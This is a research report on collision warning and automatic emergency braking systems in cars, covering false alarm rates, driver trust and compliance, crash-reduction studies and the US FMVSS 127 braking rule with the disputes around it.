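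Taking the fourth root reduces the effect of partial failures on the score. If a system's precision halves, its score falls by only 16%, and doubling the lead time (up to the maximum) offsets the loss. This is lenient, because a system can easily lengthen its lead time by giving more false alarms.

VLAlert's higher score comes almost entirely from lead time. The other three parts of the score multiply to 0.084 for VLAlert and 0.083 for Open-BADAS. The average lead times, calculated from the published scores, were about 3.4 seconds for VLAlert and 3.1 seconds for Open-BADAS.

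A system that gave an alert on every tick would have a DAUS of about 0.49, the same as VLAlert's, if it scored 0.5 for ranking. All six models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 0.50 and 0.53 for ranking. The constant alarm would have perfect recall and close to the maximum score for lead time. Its precision would be the share of ticks labelled "alert", which is about 12% judging by VLAlert's published rates. DAUS would be more useful if it included the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving.

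### Crashes that waiting misses

Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on 221 recordings in which a driver took over from a driver-assistance system for safety reasons. VLAlert gave an alert in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of the recordings, and Open-BADAS did so in 74.2%. Since every recording contains a takeover, the test can't show whether VLAlert recognised danger better or just gave alerts more often.

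A final test used 2,211 simulated crashes, seen from fixed roadside cameras instead of from a car. The table shows how often VLAlert gave an alert at any point before the crash, and how often it did so in the last two seconds before the crash.

| Type of crash | At any point before | In the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe | 100% | 98.8% |
| Rear-end | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Head-on | 93.5% | 77.6% |
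| Side impact at a junction | 69.8% | 47.8% |
| Single vehicle | 21.2% | 7.6% |

In a side impact, the other vehicle often comes into view less than two seconds before the collision, so the system has no time to observe it first. In a single-vehicle crash, there is no other road user to watch, and Wang and colleagues say that their training descriptions contain little about the vehicle's own motion.

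Crash records could help correct this kind of gap, because they show which types of crash a test should include. Single-vehicle crashes made up only 3% of the simulated set. In the US records, Qin and colleagues found that 28.8% of fatal crashes in the common scenario happened on the roadside away from a junction. Many of those probably involved one vehicle leaving the road.

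## How do false alarms change what drivers do?

False alarms annoy drivers, and alarms with no apparent cause make them less willing to brake for the next warning. However, most drivers keep forward collision warning (FCW) switched on, and when it sounds they tend to look first and brake if they see a reason to, rather than ignore it.

Annoyance and behaviour need separate evidence, because a driver can hate a beep and still brake for it, or call it harmless and ignore it.

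### How many false alarms drivers will put up with

Lerner, Dekker and colleagues (1996), in *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance*, fitted alarms to the cars of 15 people for nine weeks. The alarms sounded at random, regardless of traffic. About three times a week, a small light on the passenger's side also blinked when the alarm sounded, and a driver who saw it and pressed a button earned $4. Pressing the button at any other alarm cost $1. Drivers therefore had to check for the light at every alarm, much as they would check the road after a real warning.

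The rate of false alarms varied between four an hour and one every eight hours of driving. Each day, drivers rated their annoyance from 1 (none) to 9 (extreme), with 5 meaning "tolerable". The average was 3.85 at four alarms an hour and 2.33 in the first week, when the rate was one an hour. Ratings differed widely between drivers. A third of them averaged 2 or less across the whole study, but in the most annoying conditions 40–50% of ratings were 5 or higher.

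Annoyance also depended on the type of sound. A recorded voice saying "check light" once an hour annoyed drivers about as much as a beep four times an hour.

Drivers also rated how acceptable a real warning system would be if it gave the same number of false alarms. Only the voice and the four beeps an hour scored below the midpoint of the scale. Lerner and colleagues concluded that beeps should not come much more than once an hour, and that even this may be too often for the public. The Teslas in the MIT study gave one false alarm every 21 miles, which is more than one an hour at an average speed of 30 mph.

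The J2400 guideline of less than one nuisance alert a week looks strict by comparison. Lerner's participants drove about 13 hours a week, so at the lowest rate they got one or two false alarms a week. Most seemed to find that acceptable, but they knew the alarms meant nothing. A false crash warning is more alarming, and Lerner and colleagues expected their results to underestimate how much it would annoy drivers.

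### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system warns, for example by braking. Reliance is relaxing when it is silent, for example by looking away from the road for longer, expecting the car to beep if anything happens. The "cry wolf" effect is a loss of compliance after too many false alarms.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Compliance should depend on how often warnings are true, and reliance on how often silence is justified. These two rates can be very different. The system in the earlier example catches 99% of crashes and wrongly flags 1% of safe situations. About 1% of its warnings are true, but only one of its 989,902 silences comes before a crash. A driver who knew this would trust the silence almost completely but would look before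 braking hard at a warning.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave as the theory predicts. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read and required some mental arithmetic. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. For the other two groups, the alarm was wrong on 32 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other, and the students knew which kind to expect.

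| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond to a failure (with a true alarm, where there was one) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| True alarms that students agreed with | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms that students agreed with | – | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silences that students agreed with | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

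(The paper prints the first two tracking errors the other way round, but describes the perfect alarm as the better condition.)

Students who had experienced false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with a perfect alarm. They were even slower than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so they were not ignoring the alarm. Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before they responded.

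Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students responded just as quickly when the alarm sounded, but they spent more effort watching the gauge when the alarm was silent, and their tracking got worse.

False alarms also unexpectedly harmed tracking, even before an alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more harmful than misses because they reduce both compliance and reliance. This conclusion may not apply to cars. The false-alarm group heard an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds into the trial, so participants had good reason to look at the gauge in advance. Drivers go many miles between warnings and have no such reason to prepare for one.

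In the earlier example of a car 30 metres behind a slower one, complying with the warning 1.3 seconds later, the delay in this experiment, would raise the braking needed from 2.5 to about 7 metres per second squared. A driver's delay would probably be shorter, though, because glancing at the road is quicker than reading a difficult gauge.

### False alarms that drivers can understand

That experiment used only one kind of false alarm, but Lees and Lee (2007) compared two in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*. They call an alarm a "false alarm" if it seems random to the driver, and an "unnecessary alarm" if it is about a visible event that turns out to be harmless. These correspond roughly to spurious alerts and nuisance alerts.

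In a simulator, 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 drove for 27 minutes on city streets with a 35 mph limit, and all met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parked car straightening up or a vehicle ahead slowing gently to turn right. In the other five, the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a collision. Half the drivers also searched for phrases on a touchscreen as a distraction.

| | Accurate system | Nuisance alerts | Spurious alerts | No system |
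|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| True alarms | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| False alarms | 0 | 12 | 12 | – |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | – |
| Share of false alarms at which drivers braked | – | 82% | 35% | – |

The two imperfect systems had the same precision, 29%, but drivers trusted the one with nuisance alerts about as much as the accurate system and the one with spurious alerts less. System type accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust (a partial eta squared of 0.20).

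The two kinds of false alarm had opposite effects on responses to true warnings. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had heard nuisance alerts braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had heard spurious alerts slowed down less and swerved more often than those with the accurate system, much like drivers with no system. The effect on speed reduction was large (partial eta squared = 0.35).

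The groups did not differ in the fifth dangerous event, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out. Collisions were rare and about equally common with each system.

The nuisance alerts may also have taught drivers to brake for a car pulling out, whether or not they trusted the alarm, because the alerts accompanied milder versions of situations that later became dangerous. Lees and Lee acknowledge that they can't tell whether these drivers became better at recognising danger or just more inclined to brake.

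*Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016), a later simulator study, found a similar difference for advisory warnings, which come earlier and are less urgent than FCW. It tested 80 drivers, some of whom had a system that was right only 60% of the time. False alarms without an obvious reason reduced compliance when the warning combined sound with a visual display, but unnecessary alarms with a plausible reason did not.

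#### Alarms every mile

In Lees and Lee's study, drivers with either imperfect system heard about one alarm per mile, compared with about one per 100 miles for real cars in a field test that Lees and Lee cite. Dangerous events were even more concentrated in their study, with five in 27 minutes, compared with one rear-end crash or near-crash about every 106 hours in the 100-Car study.

This could bias the results in either direction. Drivers who have just avoided several collisions have good reason to take the next alarm seriously, so a simulator may underestimate how much compliance falls on real roads. But twelve false alarms in half an hour may damage trust more than twelve spread over months. Half an hour is also too short to show whether drivers who tolerate nuisance alerts at first later tire of them, as Lees and Lee suspect they might.

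### Which false alarms to filter first

Lees and Lee recommend that designers put more effort into eliminating alarms with no visible cause than into eliminating understandable ones. That seems right when comparing one alert with another. Removing a spurious alert also doesn't reduce safety, provided the filter is correct that nothing relevant is there. Removing a nuisance alert is riskier, because the car ahead might not turn off the road.

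Which kind of false alarm to reduce first also depends on how many of each kind a car produces. The Teslas gave three times as many alerts about harmless situations as spurious alerts, so eliminating all the spurious ones would do more good than eliminating all the others only if each spurious alert did more than three times as much harm. The ratio was six to one for the Volvo S90 and more than 100 to one for the Range Rover Evoque, so a filter for spurious alerts would make hardly any difference to the Evoque's drivers.

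The experiment also did not test alerts about vehicles in the next lane, which may be the most common kind of false alarm. Lees and Lee put these alerts in a separate category because drivers can understand them even though the designer didn't intend them. In the Teslas, most false alarms occurred when a vehicle was in the next lane.

Drivers seem to care whether they can see what caused an alert, and this doesn't quite match the distinction between spurious and nuisance alerts. A beep at the same bridge every morning is spurious, but the driver soon learns what sets it off. A nuisance alert about a car that turns off the road while the driver is looking at the radio may seem to have no cause. To protect trust, designers should start with the alerts that drivers can't explain, whether spurious or nuisance.

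### Evidence against "cry wolf"

In some experiments, drivers responded too much to false alarms. *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid drivers* (Maltz and Shinar, 2004) tested 135 drivers in a simulator. A system alerted 120 of them when they were less than two seconds behind the car ahead, with varying rates of false alarms and misses. These drivers kept longer, safer gaps than the 15 who had no alerts. When false alarms were frequent, drivers slowed down unnecessarily. Missed alerts had no significant effect.

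A second simulator experiment, reported in Maltz and Shinar's *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, involved 43 drivers who were doing another task at the same time. Drivers left a longer gap when the system was less reliable, but relied too much on the warnings from more reliable systems.

Lees and Lee saw signs of the same problem among undistracted drivers. Those with the accurate system were slower to lift their foot from the accelerator than those with no system, perhaps because they were waiting for the alarm. So a relevance filter that removes nearly all false alarms could lead drivers to depend on the system and be less prepared when it misses something.

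These findings don't rule out a "cry wolf" effect for urgent warnings. Responding to an alert about following distance takes little effort, because the driver only has to ease off slightly. Drivers might do that for an alarm they half believe, but they would want more evidence before braking hard. In Lehto and colleagues' overtaking experiment, drivers had more to lose by obeying, because it meant giving up a chance to pass, and some did ignore the warnings.

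Even an unreliable alarm can help a driver who isn't looking. In Lees and Lee's experiment, distracted drivers whose system gave false alarms still lifted off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers with no system. They then lost this advantage by braking less.

### What drivers do on real roads

The largest set of real-world driver responses comes from Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*. They collected data for about a year from 1,958 owners of model year 2013 General Motors cars with camera-based FCW. The cars sent numerical data but no video, so the researchers classified each alert mainly by what the vehicle ahead was doing four seconds later.

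| Situation | Share of urgent alerts | Drivers who did not brake within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slowing | 19% | 19% |
| Vehicle ahead stopped | 0.4% | 24% |
| Vehicle ahead slower but not braking, or accelerating | 31% | 54% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 2% | 66% |
| Vehicle no longer detected ahead | 47% | 81% |

Across all situations, drivers did not brake after about 60% of alerts. The breakdown suggests that they were judging each situation sensibly rather than ignoring alerts because of earlier false alarms. They usually braked when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, and usually didn't when it was about to leave their path. They couldn't know what would happen in the next four seconds, but they seem to have guessed well. The Tesla drivers, too, slowed more around warnings that the video coder judged more dangerous.

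Kass's *Unnecessary alarms* likewise describes alarms that were correct according to the system's algorithm but drew little or no response from drivers. Lees and Lee's drivers, by contrast, braked at 82% of nuisance alerts, and this difference is another reason to be cautious about simulators.

If drivers mostly judge the situation for themselves, a warning may not add much when they are already watching the road. Even with the system switched off, the General Motors cars recorded when they would have given an alert, so Flannagan and colleagues could compare drivers' reactions with and without the sound or vibration. Drivers who braked did so 0.11 seconds later with the system off than with it set to warn earliest. When the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, the difference was 0.07 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 7 feet.

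The benefit was probably much larger than this average for the few drivers who were looking away. Owners chose whether to switch the system off, and those who did may drive differently, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment.

### Whether responses change over months

A smaller General Motors test lasted long enough to look for changes over time. *Long-Term Driver Adaptation to a Forward Collision Warning System with Automatic Braking* (Nodine, 2016) presents an analysis by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. Thirty-eight drivers used 24 Cadillac SRX cars with FCW and automatic emergency braking (AEB) over a year. They drove 300,000 miles and received 6,035 collision warnings. The average was 21 warnings per 1,000 miles, but individual drivers' rates ranged from 0.7 to 101.

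Dangerous conflicts with the vehicle ahead fell by 77%, from 2.7 in the first 1,000 miles to 0.6 in the last 1,000 of 18,000, based on a curve fitted to the data. Measured by month, they fell by 66% over a year. If false alarms had gradually taught drivers to ignore the system, and this had made them less safe, conflicts should have become more common.

All the drivers had the warnings, so there was no comparison group to show whether the warnings caused the improvement. Drivers didn't slow down or leave longer gaps over time, and Nodine asks whether they were simply getting used to an unfamiliar car.

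Flannagan and colleagues' larger test supports that explanation. Collision alerts also became less frequent as the cars covered more miles, whether the system was on or off. When it was off, drivers heard no alerts, so they couldn't have been learning from them. Alerts fell most in situations that drivers can anticipate, such as approaching a car that is about to speed up. The frequency of alerts about oncoming vehicles, which drivers can't do much about, did not change.

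The Cadillac drivers were also an unusual group. All were under 30 and worked for one company, Leidos, and only 12 of them kept the cars for the longest period.

Neither test measured trust directly over time, and Nodine's presentation doesn't report what the drivers thought of the alerts. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) reports that 70% of drivers in euroFOT, a large European field test, felt that forward collision warning (FCW) increased safety. A driver can believe that and still find the alerts irritating, so it also matters whether drivers keep the system on.

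### How many drivers switch warnings off

Flannagan and colleagues recorded the settings that owners chose in everyday driving. The warning in the Chevrolet Equinox was always a beep. Cadillac owners could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and chose the seat 90% of the time.

| | Cadillac, vibrating seat | Equinox, beeps |
|---|---|---|
| FCW switched off | 6% | 17% |
| FCW on its earliest setting | 72% | 49% |
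| Lane departure warning switched off | 38% | 71% |

Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the vibrating seat makes drivers more willing to keep the warnings on. This is plausible, since passengers can't hear a vibration and it doesn't interrupt a conversation. But Cadillac buyers may differ from Equinox buyers, and the cars differ in other ways too.

Drivers were much more likely to switch off lane departure warning, which sounds when the car crosses a lane marking without signalling, than forward collision warning (FCW). Lane departure warning gave a median of 37.4 alerts per 100 miles, compared with 1.1 urgent collision alerts on the earliest FCW setting. This frequency is an obvious explanation, though drivers may also see less danger in touching a line than in approaching another car.

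Drivers generally began with the earliest FCW setting, tried others between about 5,000 and 25,000 miles, and then went back to it, although the latest setting gave half as many urgent alerts (0.54 per 100 miles). Many apparently preferred an early warning, even with some extra false alarms.

These cars are more than a decade old, and attitudes or systems may have changed since. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Fewer Drivers Disabling Lane Departure Prevention Systems* (2024) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Almost nine in ten drivers with lane departure warning and prevention kept it on. The institute suggests that drivers increasingly recognise the safety benefits, but gentler or more accurate alerts could also explain the change. Neither explanation shows how often drivers now switch off FCW.

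### Whether drivers prefer a filtered system

If false alarms damage trust, a relevance filter should improve it. Engineers on the radar-based General Motors trial in Michigan predicted in their final report for NHTSA that reducing false alarms "should lead to broader FCW customer acceptability".

LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues (2008) ran a more direct test in *On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype*. Their car used a camera to estimate which way the driver's head was pointing. A filter delayed or suppressed collision warnings if the driver was facing forward, and could make them earlier if the driver had been facing away for more than about a second. The researchers could switch the filter off to compare it with an ordinary warning system.

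Twelve people drove the car a total of about 2,000 miles on public roads. Collision warnings fell from 62 without the filter to 23 with it, or from 6.0 to 2.4 per 100 miles. The effect varied between drivers. One had 11 warnings without the filter and 4 with it, but another had 8 either way.

When asked directly, the drivers had no clear preference for either version. On more specific questions, they favoured the filtered collision or lane warnings in six areas and the unfiltered ones in one. This is weak support for the filter, but the test was too short to expect much more. Each driver heard an average of about five collision warnings without the filter and two with it, and even five are unlikely to make a driver lose trust in a system.

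The filter could also delay warnings that drivers needed. LeBlanc and colleagues considered some of these errors inevitable, because a driver can face the road without paying attention to it. In a test-track trial with 26 drivers, a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, and the results suggested that the system could give inattentive drivers more time to respond. Drivers might value the extra time, but they would notice it only in a real emergency, whereas they notice a reduction in beeps straight away.

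More than a decade later, Reinmüller (2019) still described the effects of systems that adapt to the driver as unclear. No published study seems to have switched a relevance filter on and off for long enough to change drivers' trust, and then measured how quickly they braked for a true warning. The experiments on spurious alerts suggest that drivers would brake sooner with a good filter, but Maltz and Shinar's results suggest that they might also pay less attention between warnings.

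## Do the systems prevent crashes despite false alarms, and where do regulators set the balance?

Cars with forward collision warning (FCW) run into the vehicle ahead 16% to 27% less often than similar cars without it, depending on the study, and adding automatic emergency braking (AEB) increases the reduction to about half. These figures come from police reports of real crashes, so they include any effect false alarms have on drivers. Regulators test in detail whether a car brakes when it should, but they test for unneeded braking much less thoroughly and set hardly any limits on unneeded warnings.

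### Crash rates with and without the systems

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, analyzed police-reported rear-end crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The study counted crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). Most of the systems were optional, so Cicchino compared cars that had them with the same models sold without them, after adjusting for other influences on crash risk. Volvo's low-speed braking was standard, so Cicchino compared cars that had it with other makers' luxury cars.

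| System | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Those with injuries | Crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCW alone | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed AEB, no warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| FCW and AEB | −50% | −56% | +20% |

All the reductions in the first two columns were statistically significant. A 27% reduction is substantial for a system whose warnings are mostly false. An effect that large makes sense if most false alarms do little harm and the occasional correct warning reaches a driver who is looking away.

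Automatic braking without a warning was better at preventing crashes than a warning without braking, even though the braking system worked only up to 19 mph. The cars were different, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much braking adds. But automatic braking doesn't rely on a driver who may have stopped trusting the warnings and started ignoring them.

People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, which could account for some of the benefit. The 13% drop in rear impacts among cars with FCW alone may be a sign of this, because the system does nothing about the car behind. (Drivers who brake earlier and more gently do give the car behind more time, so the warning could still have contributed.)

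The 20% increase in the last row is more worrying. As a crude comparison, suppose that a group of cars without either system hits the vehicle ahead 100 times and gets hit from behind 100 times. With FCW and AEB, the figures would be 50 and 120, so the total would fall by 15%, from 200 to 170. With FCW alone, they would be 73 and 87, so the total would fall slightly more, by 20% to 160.

Either false or correct braking could explain the extra rear impacts. A car that stops just short of a queue avoids one crash but leaves the following driver little room to avoid another. Such rear impacts should become rarer as more following cars have AEB.

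### The PARTS studies

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government share data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched factory records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB had 49.1% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 55.3% fewer such crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries.

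AEB's benefit for all such crashes rose from 44% with older versions to 53% with newer ones. An earlier analysis by PARTS, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, found a similar rise, from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

AEB that detects pedestrians had a much smaller effect, reducing injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%. That is well below the IIHS estimate of 25–27% for pedestrian crashes, which the Federal Register cites in the US braking rule.

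The injury study did not estimate the effect of FCW alone, because few newer cars have FCW without AEB. PARTS's 2022 study of model years 2015 to 2020 found that FCW alone reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 16%, compared with 49% for FCW and AEB together. The 16% is well below Cicchino's 27%, but the two studies covered different cars and used different methods, so the gap doesn't show that warnings have become less effective.

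#### How false braking could hide in the results

PARTS mainly uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which avoids having to know how far each car has travelled. It assumes that the number of times other drivers hit a type of car from behind shows how much that type is on the road:

reduction = 1 − [(crashes into the vehicle ahead ÷ impacts from behind, for cars with AEB) ÷ (the same ratio for cars without AEB)]

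Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 510 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of the first type of crash to the second is 1 without AEB and 0.51 with it, so the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 49%.

However, if a car brakes for a shadow and is hit from behind, the crash counts only as evidence of exposure. The extra crash lowers the ratio for cars with AEB and makes the system look more effective. If AEB raised impacts from behind by 20%, as in Cicchino's results, an estimated reduction of 49% would correspond to a true reduction of only about 39%.

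A separate PARTS study can be used to check this because it used the actual mileage of individual cars. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that the study found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from crash-based methods. If AEB had raised impacts from behind by 20%, the crash-based estimate should have been about 58%. The close match suggests that newer cars with AEB don't get hit from behind much more often than other cars. However, the mileage data covered only two classes of vehicle, and the uncertainty in both estimates could hide a smaller increase.

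### Why crash studies don't show the best sensitivity

These studies compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, rather than sensitive systems with stricter ones. PARTS pools systems from nine carmakers with different sensors, thresholds and filters, so an average of 49% could include one system that prevents 60% of crashes and another that prevents 38%. To keep the companies anonymous, it also reports on a class of vehicle only if at least three companies make models in it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the systems with more false alarms also prevent more crashes.

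A better test would count crashes and false alarms in one model before and after a software update that changed only the warning threshold.

The studies also don't record whether the system was on. Among Equinox owners, 17% had switched FCW off, and among Cadillac owners, 6% had. If the system in these studies was switched off at those rates, an average reduction of 49% would imply a reduction of about 59% or 52%, respectively, among owners who kept it on. This assumes that owners who switched it off would otherwise crash as often as those who kept it on.

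The results differ by driver and road. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that AEB reduced crashes by 52.3% for drivers under 25 but by only 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. In the new analysis of 495,253 crashes into the vehicle ahead, cars with AEB made up more than their expected share of crashes on curves, on ice and snow, and among older drivers.

If AEB already prevents fewer crashes on curves, using filters to make systems less sensitive there could do more harm than the false alarm figures suggest, even though the higher rate of spurious alerts on curves seems a good reason to do it. PARTS can't tell whether filters, sensors or something else caused the difference. Tyres grip less well on snow, and regional differences in how many cars have AEB could also have affected that result.

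### When the car brakes for nothing

The danger of false braking depends greatly on how long it lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h with a 20-metre gap, and the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared for one second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap by then is 15 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, so gentle braking is enough. If the front car instead keeps braking at that rate until it stops, the driver behind has to brake at almost 7 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it.

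US regulators have investigated several cases of unexpected braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints in nine months. It knew of no crashes or injuries then. Many of the drivers had been using cruise control, so AEB was not necessarily the cause. The same month, NHTSA began to investigate about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints, six of which described collisions with minor injuries. It widened the Honda investigation to about 3 million vehicles in 2024.

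Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes a third investigation, of about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA had 18 complaints of trucks braking with no obstacle on the road, or about one for every 14,000 trucks.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, because most drivers never report it. The 150 trucks that Grove and colleagues followed for up to a year braked for the wrong object nine times. At the same rate, 250,000 trucks would do so about 15,000 times. Those trucks had different systems, so this isn't an estimate for the Cascadia, but it shows how few such events might lead to a complaint. We also can't estimate the rate of serious harm from complaints, because drivers are much more likely to report a crash than a brief jolt.

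### Missed collisions at junctions

AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested for failures to prevent crashes rather than for false alarms. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four model year 2026 vehicles avoided a collision in standardised left-turn tests, but three of them failed to prevent a crash when an oncoming vehicle turned unexpectedly into their path.

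Four vehicles are too few to give a failure rate for cars in general, and the results don't show whether the software filtered out the oncoming vehicle, detected it late or had no function for that situation. They do show a risk in using false alarm data to design a filter. Among the Tesla warnings, an oncoming vehicle was in the neighbouring lane in 12.1% of false alarms and in none of the warnings about a possible crash. On that data, a filter that ignored all such vehicles would have appeared to remove false alarms without losing any warnings about a possible crash, but it would have failed AAA's test.

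### What the US standard requires

US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) applies to nearly all new passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, but it doesn't cover this situation. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that when the standard's tests involve another vehicle, that vehicle is ahead in the same lane and facing the same way.

NHTSA (2024) sets out the main requirements in its reply to carmakers' objections:

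| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which FCW and AEB must work | 10–145 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Warning | Sound and visual signal | Sound and visual signal |
| Result in track tests | No contact | No contact |

The track tests run at up to 100 km/h. Under the 2023 proposal, the car must stop by itself from up to 80 km/h, and in the fastest tests the driver brakes too. Cars must also detect pedestrians in the dark, when 77% of pedestrian deaths happen.

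This is much stricter than the voluntary commitment that 20 carmakers made in 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) says the last of them met it this year. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

#### Why avoiding contact means braking earlier

For a stationary obstacle and constant braking, the latest moment at which a car can brake and still stop in time is:

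time before impact = speed ÷ (2 × braking)

A car travelling at 80 km/h has to start braking about 1.2 seconds before it would hit an obstacle to stop in time, assuming hard braking of 9 metres per second squared. With the same braking, a car slowing from 25 to 15 mph, as in the voluntary commitment, could wait until 0.4 seconds before impact.

Suppose the vehicle ahead has almost stopped and turns off the road one second before the predicted impact. A system that waits until 0.4 seconds before impact would not brake for it, but one that has to act at 1.2 seconds would. Because higher speeds require earlier braking, they make false braking harder to avoid, even with the same camera and software.

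### Carmakers' objections and NHTSA's replies

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small manufacturer. According to Harris and colleagues, the Alliance's president later said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

The main dispute was whether carmakers could meet the no-contact requirement by 2029. The Alliance pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact at every test speed in every scenario, and that even this vehicle had failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the vehicle cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the new rule. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of models that avoided a stationary vehicle on every run rose from 10% to 56%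 in one model year. It added that the law allows standards that force carmakers to develop new technology.

Carmakers also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. This would have made the tests easier to pass but done little to prevent false braking. At 80 km/h, a car allowed to hit the target at 10 km/h could start braking only about 0.02 seconds later than one that had to stop completely.

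Variation between test runs matters more. The Alliance cited NHTSA tests in which the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car that started braking 0.15 seconds too late at 80 km/h would hit the target at about 28 km/h. To pass reliably, a designer would have to make the car brake even earlier, which makes false braking more likely. NHTSA answered that the rule doesn't specify when a car must brake, and that manufacturers are responsible for controlling the variation.

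NHTSA refused a request from the Alliance and other petitioners to allow cars several attempts at each test, such as requiring five passes out of seven. A car that avoids contact on 95% of runs would have about a 36% chance of passing 20 different tests with one attempt at each, and about a 93% chance under the five-out-of-seven rule. But a car that hits the target on one run in five would pass any given test 85% of the time under that rule.

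It also refused to allow a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the system may switch itself off in certain situations. Carmakers therefore can't rely on drivers to disable a system that brakes too often, which gives them a reason to reduce false braking. But drivers of a badly designed car have no simple remedy.

### The two tests for false braking

FMVSS 127 includes two tests in which the car should not brake. According to JD Supra, the 2023 proposal had the car drive over a steel trench plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other, both at 80 km/h.

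A car fails if its automatic braking adds more than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. A car can therefore pass even if it brakes noticeably for no reason, since one second at 0.25 g slows it by about 9 km/h.

The tests can catch a badly designed system. A steel plate reflects radar strongly, and a system that gave false alarms between parked cars would be unbearable in a city. But the tests cover few of the situations that caused false alarms in the field studies. Neither includes a bridge, a guardrail on a bend, a shadow, or a vehicle ahead that turns off the road. Vehicles that left or entered the lane caused 32% of urgent alerts in the General Motors trial.

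A handful of runs is also too few to measure how often a rare error occurs. A car that wrongly braked at one steel plate in ten would pass a single run 90% of the time, but a driver who crossed a plate every working day would experience false braking about twice a month. Carmakers also know both scenarios in advance and can tune their software to pass them.

NHTSA kept these two tests in the final rule after considering two alternatives, listed in the contents of the Federal Register document as process documentation and data storage. Stored data could have been more useful than either track test because it could show what made cars brake on ordinary roads.

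### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the deadline for major carmakers would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and small manufacturers would have until 2032. Despite the title, this is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule.

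In 2024, NHTSA said test results showed that compliance by 2029 was practicable. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and set procedures for checking that a car detects AEB faults. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The carmakers' lawsuit against the rule, filed in January 2025, was still on hold in April 2026.

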